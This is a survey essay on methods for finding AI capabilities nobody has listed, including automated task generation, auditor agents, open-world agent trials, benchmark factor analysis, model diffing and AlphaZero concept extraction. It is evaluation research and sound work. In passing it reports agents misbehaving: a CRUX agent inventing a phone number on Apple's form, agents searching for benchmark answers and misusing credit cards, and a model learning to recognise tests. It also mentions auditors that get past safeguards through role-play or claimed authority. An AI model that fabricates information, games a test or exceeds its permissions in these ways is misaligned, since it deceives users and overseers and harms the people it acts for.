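In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one language model, the "scientist", write tasks for a subject model to attempt. The same model can play both parts. The idea comes from a branch of AI research in which programs keep producing new and varied things, such as designs for robot bodies, without working towards a fixed goal.

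The program keeps an archive of *task families*, each a small group of tasks that test the same skill. The researchers start the archive off with trivial families, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. Each round then has five steps:

1. The scientist reads the code of an earlier family that the subject solved, along with summaries of several others. Its instructions ask for something new that might reveal surprising abilities or failures.
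2. It writes a new family as a short Python program, which contains two tasks, the instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. If code can't check the answer, as with a short story, the program asks a judge model for a yes or no.
3. The subject tries the tasks. The scientist looks at the result and can revise the family up to five times, to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
4. The program makes an embedding of the family and finds its five nearest neighbours in the archive. GPT-4o compares them and decides whether the new family is "interestingly new". If not, the program discards it.
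5. The subject's result comes from five repeated attempts, with 60% as the pass mark. The program records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as failure modes.

After thousands of rounds, the program clusters the surviving tasks. The scientist then names the clusters, picks out surprising results and writes a report on the subject.

### What 5,000 rounds produced

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. After 5,000 rounds, the archive had 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, on subjects including musical notation, contract drafting and recipes. The run cost \$450, or about nine cents a round and 34 cents for each task kept. GPT-4o passed every task in the legal and recipe clusters, but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics.

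The researchers paid online participants to check the tasks and the scores. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic scores with people's, Lu and colleagues used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of answers passed by the program that people also passed, and $R$ is the share of answers passed by people that the program also passed. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the result was 0.86. The automatic scores were slightly too generous, and agreed less well with people's on tasks that people rated very difficult.

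Two further runs changed one of the models. Llama3-8B is a much smaller model from Meta.

| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Share of rounds | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 28% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% | 46 |

Claude proposed more unusual and interdisciplinary tasks than GPT-4o did, at about one and a half times the cost. In the main experiment, about 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end of the run. An auditor might use that rate to estimate how much remains undiscovered.

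These models are long out of date, and a current one would presumably write harder and more varied tasks. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extends the task generator for a different purpose, to help breed new models. The system merges small models and keeps the resulting models that do well on tasks the others fail. The researchers then count how many benchmark questions at least one model in a team of eight can answer. The teams beat much larger single models on this measure, but on average they scored only about 2% better than one ordinary small model that tried each question eight times. This is fairly weak evidence that the invented tasks brought out new skills. The system also drops tasks that no model can solve. An auditor would want to keep them, because a later model's success on one could reveal a new ability.

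### Does it reach the unknown unknowns?

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed tests miss unknown unknowns and that their method can help find them. The method does produce tasks that few people would put in a benchmark. For example, Claude generated a task in which GPT-4o had to design a language for a species that lives in dark water and navigates by echoes. But an unusual task doesn't necessarily reveal an unknown ability, and people already knew that GPT-4o could do imaginative writing.

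*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes unknown unknowns from "unknown knowns", which are risks that another field has documented but safety tests overlook. For example, an auditor trained in computer security might not think to test whether a model can identify anonymous writers, a problem linguists already study. A language model trained on text from both fields might propose that test. Automated proposals are probably most useful for finding unknown knowns.

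For abilities that no field has described, the range of tasks the scientist thinks of limits the search much as a taxonomy would, except that nobody can read it in advance. When Claude wrote the tasks, nine of the 46 clusters had "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. These nine held 633 tasks, more than a fifth of the total. The novelty filter may have encouraged this, because it could count a quantum-inspired story and a quantum-inspired song as different tasks.

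Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o three times for 500 rounds with different random choices, and got roughly the same spread of tasks each time. They count this as an advantage because it gives a stable picture of the model being tested. But it is a drawback for finding unlisted abilities, because repeat runs mostly produce the same kinds of tasks.

More rounds help only with tests that the scientist might eventually propose. Suppose the scientist has a 1 in 50,000 chance in each round of proposing a test for identifying writers. A run of 5,000 rounds then has about a 10% chance of including one. At nine cents a round, an auditor could raise this to 95% with 150,000 rounds, for \$13,500.

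Newer models may be less limited, though there is some evidence that the problem remains. *Beyond One Path* (2026) tested how well eight models could find different solutions to the same problem. The best scored 53.6%, compared with a human average of 79.9%. When one approach was unavailable, the models tended to switch to another tool that worked on the same principle, and seldom tried a different principle. This evidence is indirect, because finding several solutions isn't the same as inventing tests.

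The program's rules narrow the search further. The scientist's instructions discourage combining too many concepts in one task. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the search could miss an unlisted ability that is a new combination of familiar ones. The tasks are also single text exchanges with answers of at most 1,000 tokens, so the program could not have found o3's skill at working out where photographs were taken, or anything that takes an agent several hours.

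The scientist can't download data or open files either, so it has to supply both the question and a way to check the answer. To test whether the subject can recognise an obscure columnist's writing, it would have to reproduce one of the columns and the author's name from memory. An auditor could fix this fairly easily by giving the scientist a library of real documents and photos with known authors and locations.

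### Old puzzles and doubtful marks

Several of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight involve well-known puzzles or close variants of them. In one, GPT-4o arranged the numbers 1 to 9 in a grid so that every row, column and diagonal added up to 15. In another, it solved a riddle that, as printed in their appendix, has practically the same clues as the zebra puzzle, which has circulated since the 1960s. The Englishman lives in the red house, the Spaniard owns the dog, and the solver has to work out who drinks water and who owns the zebra. The researchers call their version a novel variant of Einstein's riddle and could not find it online. But GPT-4o had very probably seen the zebra puzzle in training, so solving this version is poor evidence of an unexpected ability to reason.

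Scoring is a more serious weakness. The automatic judge passed about the same share of answers at every level of difficulty, while the share that human graders passed fell steeply as tasks got harder. The judge was therefore probably passing many wrong answers on the hardest tasks, where a success would also be most surprising. If no earlier model had an ability, the judge may lack it too, and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

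Even the examples the researchers chose as illustrations are less clear than they look. In one example of a surprising success, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top, which suggests a block with a pyramid for a roof. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid and gave its height as 3 units, but then gave the object's total height as 5.

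One of the failures Lu and colleagues reported may have been a correct answer. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, and they concluded that it had missed the last step. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the instructions literally would have given the same answer.

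Someone also has to find the interesting results. All 1,330 tasks in the main experiment ended up in one of the 25 clusters, the smallest of which had 19 tasks, so a single remarkable result doesn't get its own cluster. Lu and colleagues first asked online participants to mark the tasks they found surprising, but they marked about 37%, too many to be useful. The researchers then asked a model to predict what people would find surprising, but it flagged some trivial successes and missed failures the researchers found surprising. In the end, the researchers chose the examples by hand. An auditor who paid for 150,000 rounds would have tens of thousands of tasks to sort through.

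Lu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They sensibly recommend using a group of different scientist models, and adding the method to existing safety tests without dropping any. A third or fourth scientist would probably add more, since Claude covered most of the same areas as GPT-4o and added some of its own. But models trained on much the same text may share blind spots. GPT-4o also decided what counted as new in all three runs, to keep them comparable, so Claude's ideas were saved only if GPT-4o judged them new. An auditor using several scientists should probably let each of them save some tasks that the others would reject.

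### Choosing what to test next

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) also uses a scientist model, but a person first chooses the domain, which was mathematics in the experiments. OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as linear equations and Taylor series, and wrote 8,529 tasks. The method, called ACE, then uses *active learning*, choosing each new test by how much it is expected to add to earlier results.

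ACE makes an embedding of each capability's description and compresses it to a point $z$ on a map with two dimensions. It assumes that the subject's score, $f(z)$, varies smoothly across the map. For example, a model that is good at factoring expressions is probably good at linear equations too. A statistical method called a Gaussian process uses the scores so far to estimate the others, and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. In the simplest case, with one tested capability at distance $d$ and no random error, the remaining uncertainty under a common version of the method is

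$$\mathrm{Var}[f(z)] = \sigma^2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty before any testing, and $\ell$ sets how far across the map one result reduces uncertainty. If $\ell$ is 1, a capability at distance 0.5 from the tested one keeps 22% of its original uncertainty, while one at distance 2 keeps 98%. One version of ACE always tests the most uncertain capability next. Another picks the test that should most reduce the average uncertainty over all capabilities. This second version reduced uncertainty faster in the experiments.

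This saves money, but it makes an isolated surprise easy to miss. The formula's uncertainty depends on where the tested capability lies on the map, not on its score. Suppose a model is poor at describing a writer's style but can identify writers, and the two skills lie close together on the map. After a bad result on style, ACE would predict a bad result on identification with some confidence, and would probably test other capabilities instead. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a different selection rule for finding what a model is best at, but that rule uses the same smooth map.

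The 78 capabilities were also fixed before the active learning began. The researchers want ACE to generate new capabilities as it runs, which would make it more open-ended, although someone would still choose the domain. For now, ACE is better suited to finding weak or untested areas within a subject than to finding abilities outside it.

ACE's automatic check of its own answer keys was fairly accurate. People worked through 180 tasks and agreed with the check on 165. In the other 15, it had rejected 14 correct solutions and accepted one wrong one. Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for this method, yet the researchers still found that many tasks within a capability were too similar.

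### Auditors that start from a human suggestion

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, seems more open-ended because its auditor model can hold long conversations with the subject. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor starts with a *seed instruction* that specifies the kind of audit. It then builds an artificial scenario for the conversation, and can normally go back and try another approach. Version 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions.

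The auditor can improvise the scenario, but the seed usually determines what the auditor looks for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each seed names a known failure, and the auditor invents a new scenario that might produce it. To test whether the subject will help with a harmful request, for example, the auditor might disguise the request as role-play or claim some authority. This could usefully reveal a new way around a model's safeguards, but the judge scores only how far the subject helped. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studied auditors looking for three named behaviours in programming agents, including sycophancy, and found that the scores can also depend on the background material the auditor receives.

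*AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, leaves more room for unexpected findings. In one set-up, Petri runs 106 seeds three times each, and a judge scores the transcripts for anything concerning and for "unprompted bizarre behavior". The second score isn't tied to a particular behaviour, so it can flag behaviours that nobody listed. An investigating agent can then read the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores. However, the judge may not find it bizarre when a model politely names the author of a newspaper column.

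The design of *AuditBench* would also work well for testing Lu and colleagues' method. Researchers could train a model to have an odd skill, such as reading an invented cipher, and count how often the scientist discovers it. The published experiments used ordinary models whose full range of abilities was unknown, so they couldn't measure what share of those abilities the method found.

Other tools generate new tests for familiar purposes. In *EvoProbe* (2026), models write new hacking exercises after seeing 17 examples from Cybench, but each exercise must centre on skills from an assigned category. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides its budget between exploring new areas and examining promising ones more closely, but it searches for recurring kinds of failure rather than surprising successes.

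### Giving an agent a real job

Another approach is to give a model one long job outside the laboratory. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call such trials *open-world evaluations* in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. These evaluations typically involve very few tasks, set in the real world, that would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they read its logs in detail afterwards. The category is loosely defined, and some of the trials the researchers discuss took place in closed environments.

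They argue that benchmarks can be wrong in both directions. Benchmark tasks must be precisely specified and automatically scored, and developers can train a model on tasks of exactly that kind, so a high score may exaggerate what the model can do elsewhere. A low score may understate a model's ability, because an agent may fail when a website requires proof that it is human. Benchmarks also measure average performance, usually on a small budget, but early warning of a new ability requires knowing the best that a model can do with plenty of money and some help.

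The longer online version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes several earlier open-ended tests. In one, an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. In another, a group of agents tried to raise money for charity. In a third, Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at a cost of about \$20,000. In an early trial, Claude played a Pokémon game and got stuck at one point for nearly 80 hours.

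Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such trials regularly and keep better records. In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in whether the agent could handle certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for long periods, and gave it a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. They told the agent that this was an evaluation. Knowing this might change how a model behaves, but publishing the app would still show that the model is able to do it.

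After two rehearsals, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of where to find its login details. The app works, except that its sound switch does nothing.

The trial cost about \$1,000 in model usage fees. Building and submitting the app cost \$25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. Setting up the computer and accounts took eight hours of work and another \$50.

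The logs showed two behaviors that the researchers had not set out to test. The first, a matter of propensity, was that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, even though it had earlier asked for help with its login details. The second is closer to an unlisted ability. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, and its running cost fell from \$35 an hour to \$3. A test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed both behaviors.

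### What a few long trials can establish

One success shows that something is possible, at least with this much money and help, but it gives very little information about how often the agent would succeed. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%, and one failure is compatible with any rate below 95%. Small trials are therefore poor for ranking models but can be good for early warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because someone could use agents to flood its App Store with apps.

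Failures are harder to interpret, as a later CRUX trial illustrates. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, \$3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and recommended rejecting both. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

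The original authors knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have favoured their own approach. The agents' software may also have caused the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with a different model and different software. The new agent failed in much the same ways, which makes a problem with the first set-up less likely, but two research questions are too few to support general conclusions. The researchers had planned to test newer models, and they say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they will repeat such trials regularly.

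The result also matters for automated discovery, which requires a scientist model to do a kind of open-ended research. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When reviews criticised the design of their studies, the agents mostly added caveats. A scientist model that worked like this might notice an odd result but fail to follow it up.

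People also choose the jobs in open-world trials, so the main task always tests an ability that somebody had thought of. Unlisted abilities are more likely to appear in how the agent does the job. The logs of one long trial can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no analysis is guaranteed to find everything of interest. They published the full logs of the app trial so that others can look for what they missed.

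Auditors can also learn more from ordinary tests by reading the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about \$40,000 in total. The researchers used a language model to help read the logs and found behaviour that nobody had previously reported. Some agents searched the web for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights. These are mostly propensities, but reading logs could also reveal an ability that the benchmark's score does not measure.

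### What chat training may hide

Nearly all of these tests give instructions to an assistant. Some researchers argue that this hides abilities that a *base model* would show. A base model has learned to predict how text continues but hasn't yet been trained to answer as an assistant. A model can continue an unsigned draft better if it works out who is writing and what they know, so learning to predict text should encourage such inferences. Developers then train chat models to avoid making things up, which may also teach them not to make bold guesses. A chat model might therefore decline to name an author even when it could guess correctly.

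The usual examples involve models identifying writers. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, reportedly used GPT-4's base model as a writing assistant, and the text it produced repeatedly named Drexler as the author. In another story, a programmer gave a base model two paragraphs of a draft blog post, and it soon produced a web link containing the programmer's name.

These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to repeat stories about correct guesses than wrong ones. Drexler's draft may also have discussed ideas that readers already associate with him. To test the claim, a developer could give the same unsigned passages to a model before and after its chat training, and count the right and wrong names each version gives. The passages would have to be new, so that neither version could have memorized them.

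An ability that disappears in chat training may matter less, because the public generally can't use the base versions of the leading models and so may never encounter it. But it may not have disappeared completely, and someone might bring it back with an unusual prompt or a little more training. It could also be an early sign of what later chat models will do openly.

Further training can add abilities too. o3 had been trained extensively beyond its base model, and users needed only a simple request to get it to use its skill with photos. An auditor who tested only base models could therefore miss abilities that the finished product has.

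Lu and colleagues' program could work with a base model if the scientist wrote the beginnings of documents instead of instructions. For the unsigned newspaper column, it could add "About the author" after the last paragraph and check the name the model wrote next.

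## Can comparing models or examining their internals reveal an ability before it has a name?

Open-ended testing depends on a person or a model thinking of the right task. An auditor can also start by finding something odd about a model and then work out what it is. The oddity might be in the model's test scores, in how its answers differ from an older model's, or inside the network.

### Scores that don't fit the pattern

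A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically.

Psychologists use *factor analysis* to summarize such correlations in human test scores, and it works in the same way for AI models. It treats the score of model $m$ on test $b$ as

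$$x_{mb} = \mu_b + \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_{bk} f_{mk} + \varepsilon_{mb}.$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the average score on the test, $f_{mk}$ is the model's level on factor $k$, and the loading $\lambda_{bk}$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The *residual* $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is the part of the score that the factors don't explain.

Suppose models average 30% on a test of literary knowledge, and the test has loadings of 10 on one factor and 5 on a second. A new model's levels on these factors, estimated from its other scores, are 1.5 and −1. Its predicted score is 30 + 15 − 5, or 40%. If the model scores 75%, the auditor has a reason to read its answers and may discover that it is recognising the writers of unsigned extracts.

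In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the performance of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and they interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They also reported that the factor model fitted the data somewhat poorly, as they expected with so few language models.

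Other studies have found different numbers of factors. Ilić and Gignac found one factor that explained 85% of the variation among 591 models, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a second analysis by the same pair where two factors fit acceptably. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the requirements of factor analysis, such as a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Factor analysis can't help an audit find an ability that affects none of the tests.

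The largest recent analysis is by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest. Two factors gave the best predictions, and their final method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. When they predicted a benchmark's scores without using any other benchmark from its category, such as mathematics, they found no significant change in accuracy.

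They also report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation among models. That figure comes from small parts of the table with no missing scores, such as 11 models on seven benchmarks or six models on 13. With only six models, five factors would fit any scores perfectly, so it is less impressive that two explain 90%.

Even in a complete table, explaining a high percentage of the variation wouldn't rule out unusual abilities. Suppose the scores on each of 133 benchmarks have a standard deviation of 15 points across 84 models. If one model scores 35 points above its prediction on one benchmark, that gap accounts for only about 0.05% of the total variation. Two factors could explain 99% of the variation and still miss this model's ability, which weakens the argument some people draw from the factor results for a short, fixed list of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,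 2026) makes a related point about psychology, where "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities and not how many there are.

### How surprising is a surprising score?

In the literature example, the model scored 35 points higher than predicted. If the typical error of such predictions is 8 points, this gap is about 4.4 times the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a score that far above the predicted one would occur about once in 165,000 predictions.

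But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their prediction errors were heavy-tailed, with large errors much more common than a bell curve implies. On one standard heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, also scaled to 8 points), the same result would occur about once in 90 predictions. A table of 2,604 scores would then contain about 29 such results by chance. An auditor should therefore compare a surprising score with the actual prediction errors for similar models and tests.

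A high score can also have ordinary explanations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points, and the model may have seen the questions in training. The auditor should first repeat the test with the same software and new questions. If the score stays high, the auditor should then identify which questions the model gets right and write more like them.

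The best published examples of residuals reveal specialization that people already suspected. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a single factor to describe how 179 models performed on 38 benchmarks. Their formula has the same S-shape as the earlier one for a single test item, but applies to whole benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies are optimizing for different things.

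Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result with a related method. The first component captured about half of the variation and looked like general capability. A much weaker second component favoured agentic tasks over vision and advanced mathematics, and a colleague of the author recognised it as "Claude".

The article gives two possible reasons why one component explains so much. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The answer affects how useful residuals are, since they reveal only abilities that are out of line with a model's general level. If every strong model learned to identify anonymous writers, the factors would predict a high score on an authorship test, leaving no large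 residual.

Analyzing individual questions may reveal abilities that a total score hides, such as the ability to answer the ten authorship questions in the earlier example of a 1,000-question reasoning test. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimates factors from individual questions, and an auditor could use a similar method to find a few questions that a model unexpectedly gets right. However, this can reveal an ability only if the test already includes questions that require it.

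### Comparing the answers of two models

*Model diffing* means looking for systematic differences between two models, much as a programmer compares two versions of a file. The simplest way is to give both models the same prompts and compare their answers.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two models' answers. The researchers embedded and clustered these differences, and a language model turned each cluster into a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the behaviour appeared more in one model's answer than in the other's, and how often that was the model the hypothesis named.

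The researchers compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer one. The method found several undocumented changes, including more tables and mathematical notation in the preview. They confirmed both by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable model's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. This is good evidence that the method can find a real change that nobody specified in advance, though using tables more often is a propensity rather than an ability.

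The team also tested models with planted behaviours. One model, trained on bad financial advice, gave harmful advice more generally. The method detected this even though the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the test prompts. It missed another model's hidden assumption that the user was female, and reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few WildChat prompts could have revealed the assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those.

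An unlisted ability could easily go undetected in the same way. If one prompt in 5,000 includes an unsigned text that the new model could attribute, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about an 18% chance of including one, and a single example is unlikely to form a cluster. The auditor could add a library of unsigned texts, medical images or holiday photos to the prompts, but would then be choosing in advance which abilities to look for. Kempf and colleagues warn that their evaluation can't measure how many true differences the methods miss, and that nobody has tested the methods enough to rely on them alone in a safety audit.

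### Comparing what happens inside

A model may contain useful information that it doesn't put into words. As it processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of such directions, called *features*, and describes each activation using only a few of them. It learns the features from the activations, so researchers don't need to specify them in advance.

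A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models. Feature $i$ has a direction $d_i^A$ in model A and another, $d_i^B$, in model B. The relative size of the two gives a rough measure of whether the feature belongs to A alone:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means only A does. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features because a feature that helps describe both models reduces total error more than one that describes only one of them.

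In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the design to correct for this. Their crosscoder, developed in work connected with Anthropic, reserves some features for each model by fixing the other model's direction for those features at zero. It can also compare models with different architectures, which matters because new models are often built differently from old ones.

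The researchers first compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Qwen's own features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. To check that the features affected behaviour, they used *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote something close to propaganda when they strengthened the Communist Party feature, and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Across 30 prompts, steering each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

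Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features like these. But their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a feature they hadn't expected, which controls GPT-OSS's refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up. The feature therefore controls a propensity to refuse and doesn't show a hidden ability to recite books. It is still the best example here of an internal comparison finding something the researchers didn't know to look for.

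Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the features assigned to only one model are false alarms, meaning that they don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate for the real models because nobody has a complete list of the true differences. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than the older ones did but generally raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, since an auditor can check a false alarm but not a feature that the crosscoder never found.

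The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but some runs lacked the American exceptionalism feature or narrower ones on subjects such as Taiwan. An auditor would need to train several crosscoders, and a feature that appears in only one of them may still be real.

Comparing a model with its own earlier version is more common but also has difficulties. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, tracked features through successive stages of training and recovered features for behaviours planted in test models, including inserting security flaws into code. They already knew what they had planted, so this shows only that the method can find a known target. According to later work on the site, two models can also differ in the direction of a feature they share. Dumas, Minder and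 Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that crosscoders can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, and that simpler methods found more features specific to the chat model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that Anthropic used diffing in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise tests over the course of training. They also suggest that diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release, but nobody has shown this.

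### Grouping examples by the machinery they use

Researchers can also look for separate skills inside a single model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues grouped pieces of text by which parts of a language model helped predict them.

For each example, the researchers calculated the *gradient*, a list of how much a small change to each of the model's internal settings would affect its prediction error. Two examples that rely on the same machinery should have similar gradients. The similarity of examples $i$ and $j$ is $\hat{g}_i \cdot \hat{g}_j$, where $\hat{g}_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, scaled to length 1. A clustering program then sorted the examples into 400 groups, each of which might correspond to a skill.

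Ordinary embeddings often group texts by subject, but gradients don't have to. If the model used the same mechanism to recognise the writers of gardening columns and political speeches, the gradients for both kinds of text should be similar even though their subjects differ. But the method assumes that each prediction depends on only one skill. The researchers say this is probably unrealistic, and identifying a writer presumably involves several skills.

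Rare skills would also be hard to find. In the theory behind the method, which *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) explains, networks learn the most useful skills first and use later ones less often, following a power law. If frequency fell with the square of a skill's place in the order, the model would use the hundredth skill 10,000 times less often than the first. A text sample with plenty of examples of common skills might have none of the hundredth.

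### Chess ideas that people didn't have

The most direct attempt to extract knowledge that humans didn't have comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* tested its network for human concepts and found many. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), looked for concepts that humans lacked.

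They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers assumed that it often prefers the chosen line because some concept is more present there than in a rejected line. They therefore looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that satisfies

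$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^+$ is the activation at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same step of the rejected one. Among the directions that qualify, the method prefers one with few non-zero numbers.

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. The chosen line goes through (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the rejected line goes through (1, 1) and (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) works because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step because 2 is less than 3. For concepts that involve AlphaZero avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

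This produces many directions, most of them useless. The researchers removed any that they couldn't use to teach another player. For each concept, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions showing the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

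A second filter checked for novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts without being told what they were. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

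| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the black king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

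The study is small and had no comparison group that studied strong but unrelated AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although players at this level already do so routinely. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain would still be more than twice the larger error.

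*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same work, also reports a check similar to steering. When the researchers amplified the direction for a known concept, AlphaZero's moves became more typical of that concept. This makes it more likely that the directions affect play rather than merely accompany it.

This is unusually easy in chess, because AlphaZero supplies a reliable answer to each puzzle and its search provides a rejected line to compare with every chosen one. An auditor of a language model usually has neither. Schut and colleagues think their approach could extend to other systems but haven't tried it.

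### From a feature to an ability

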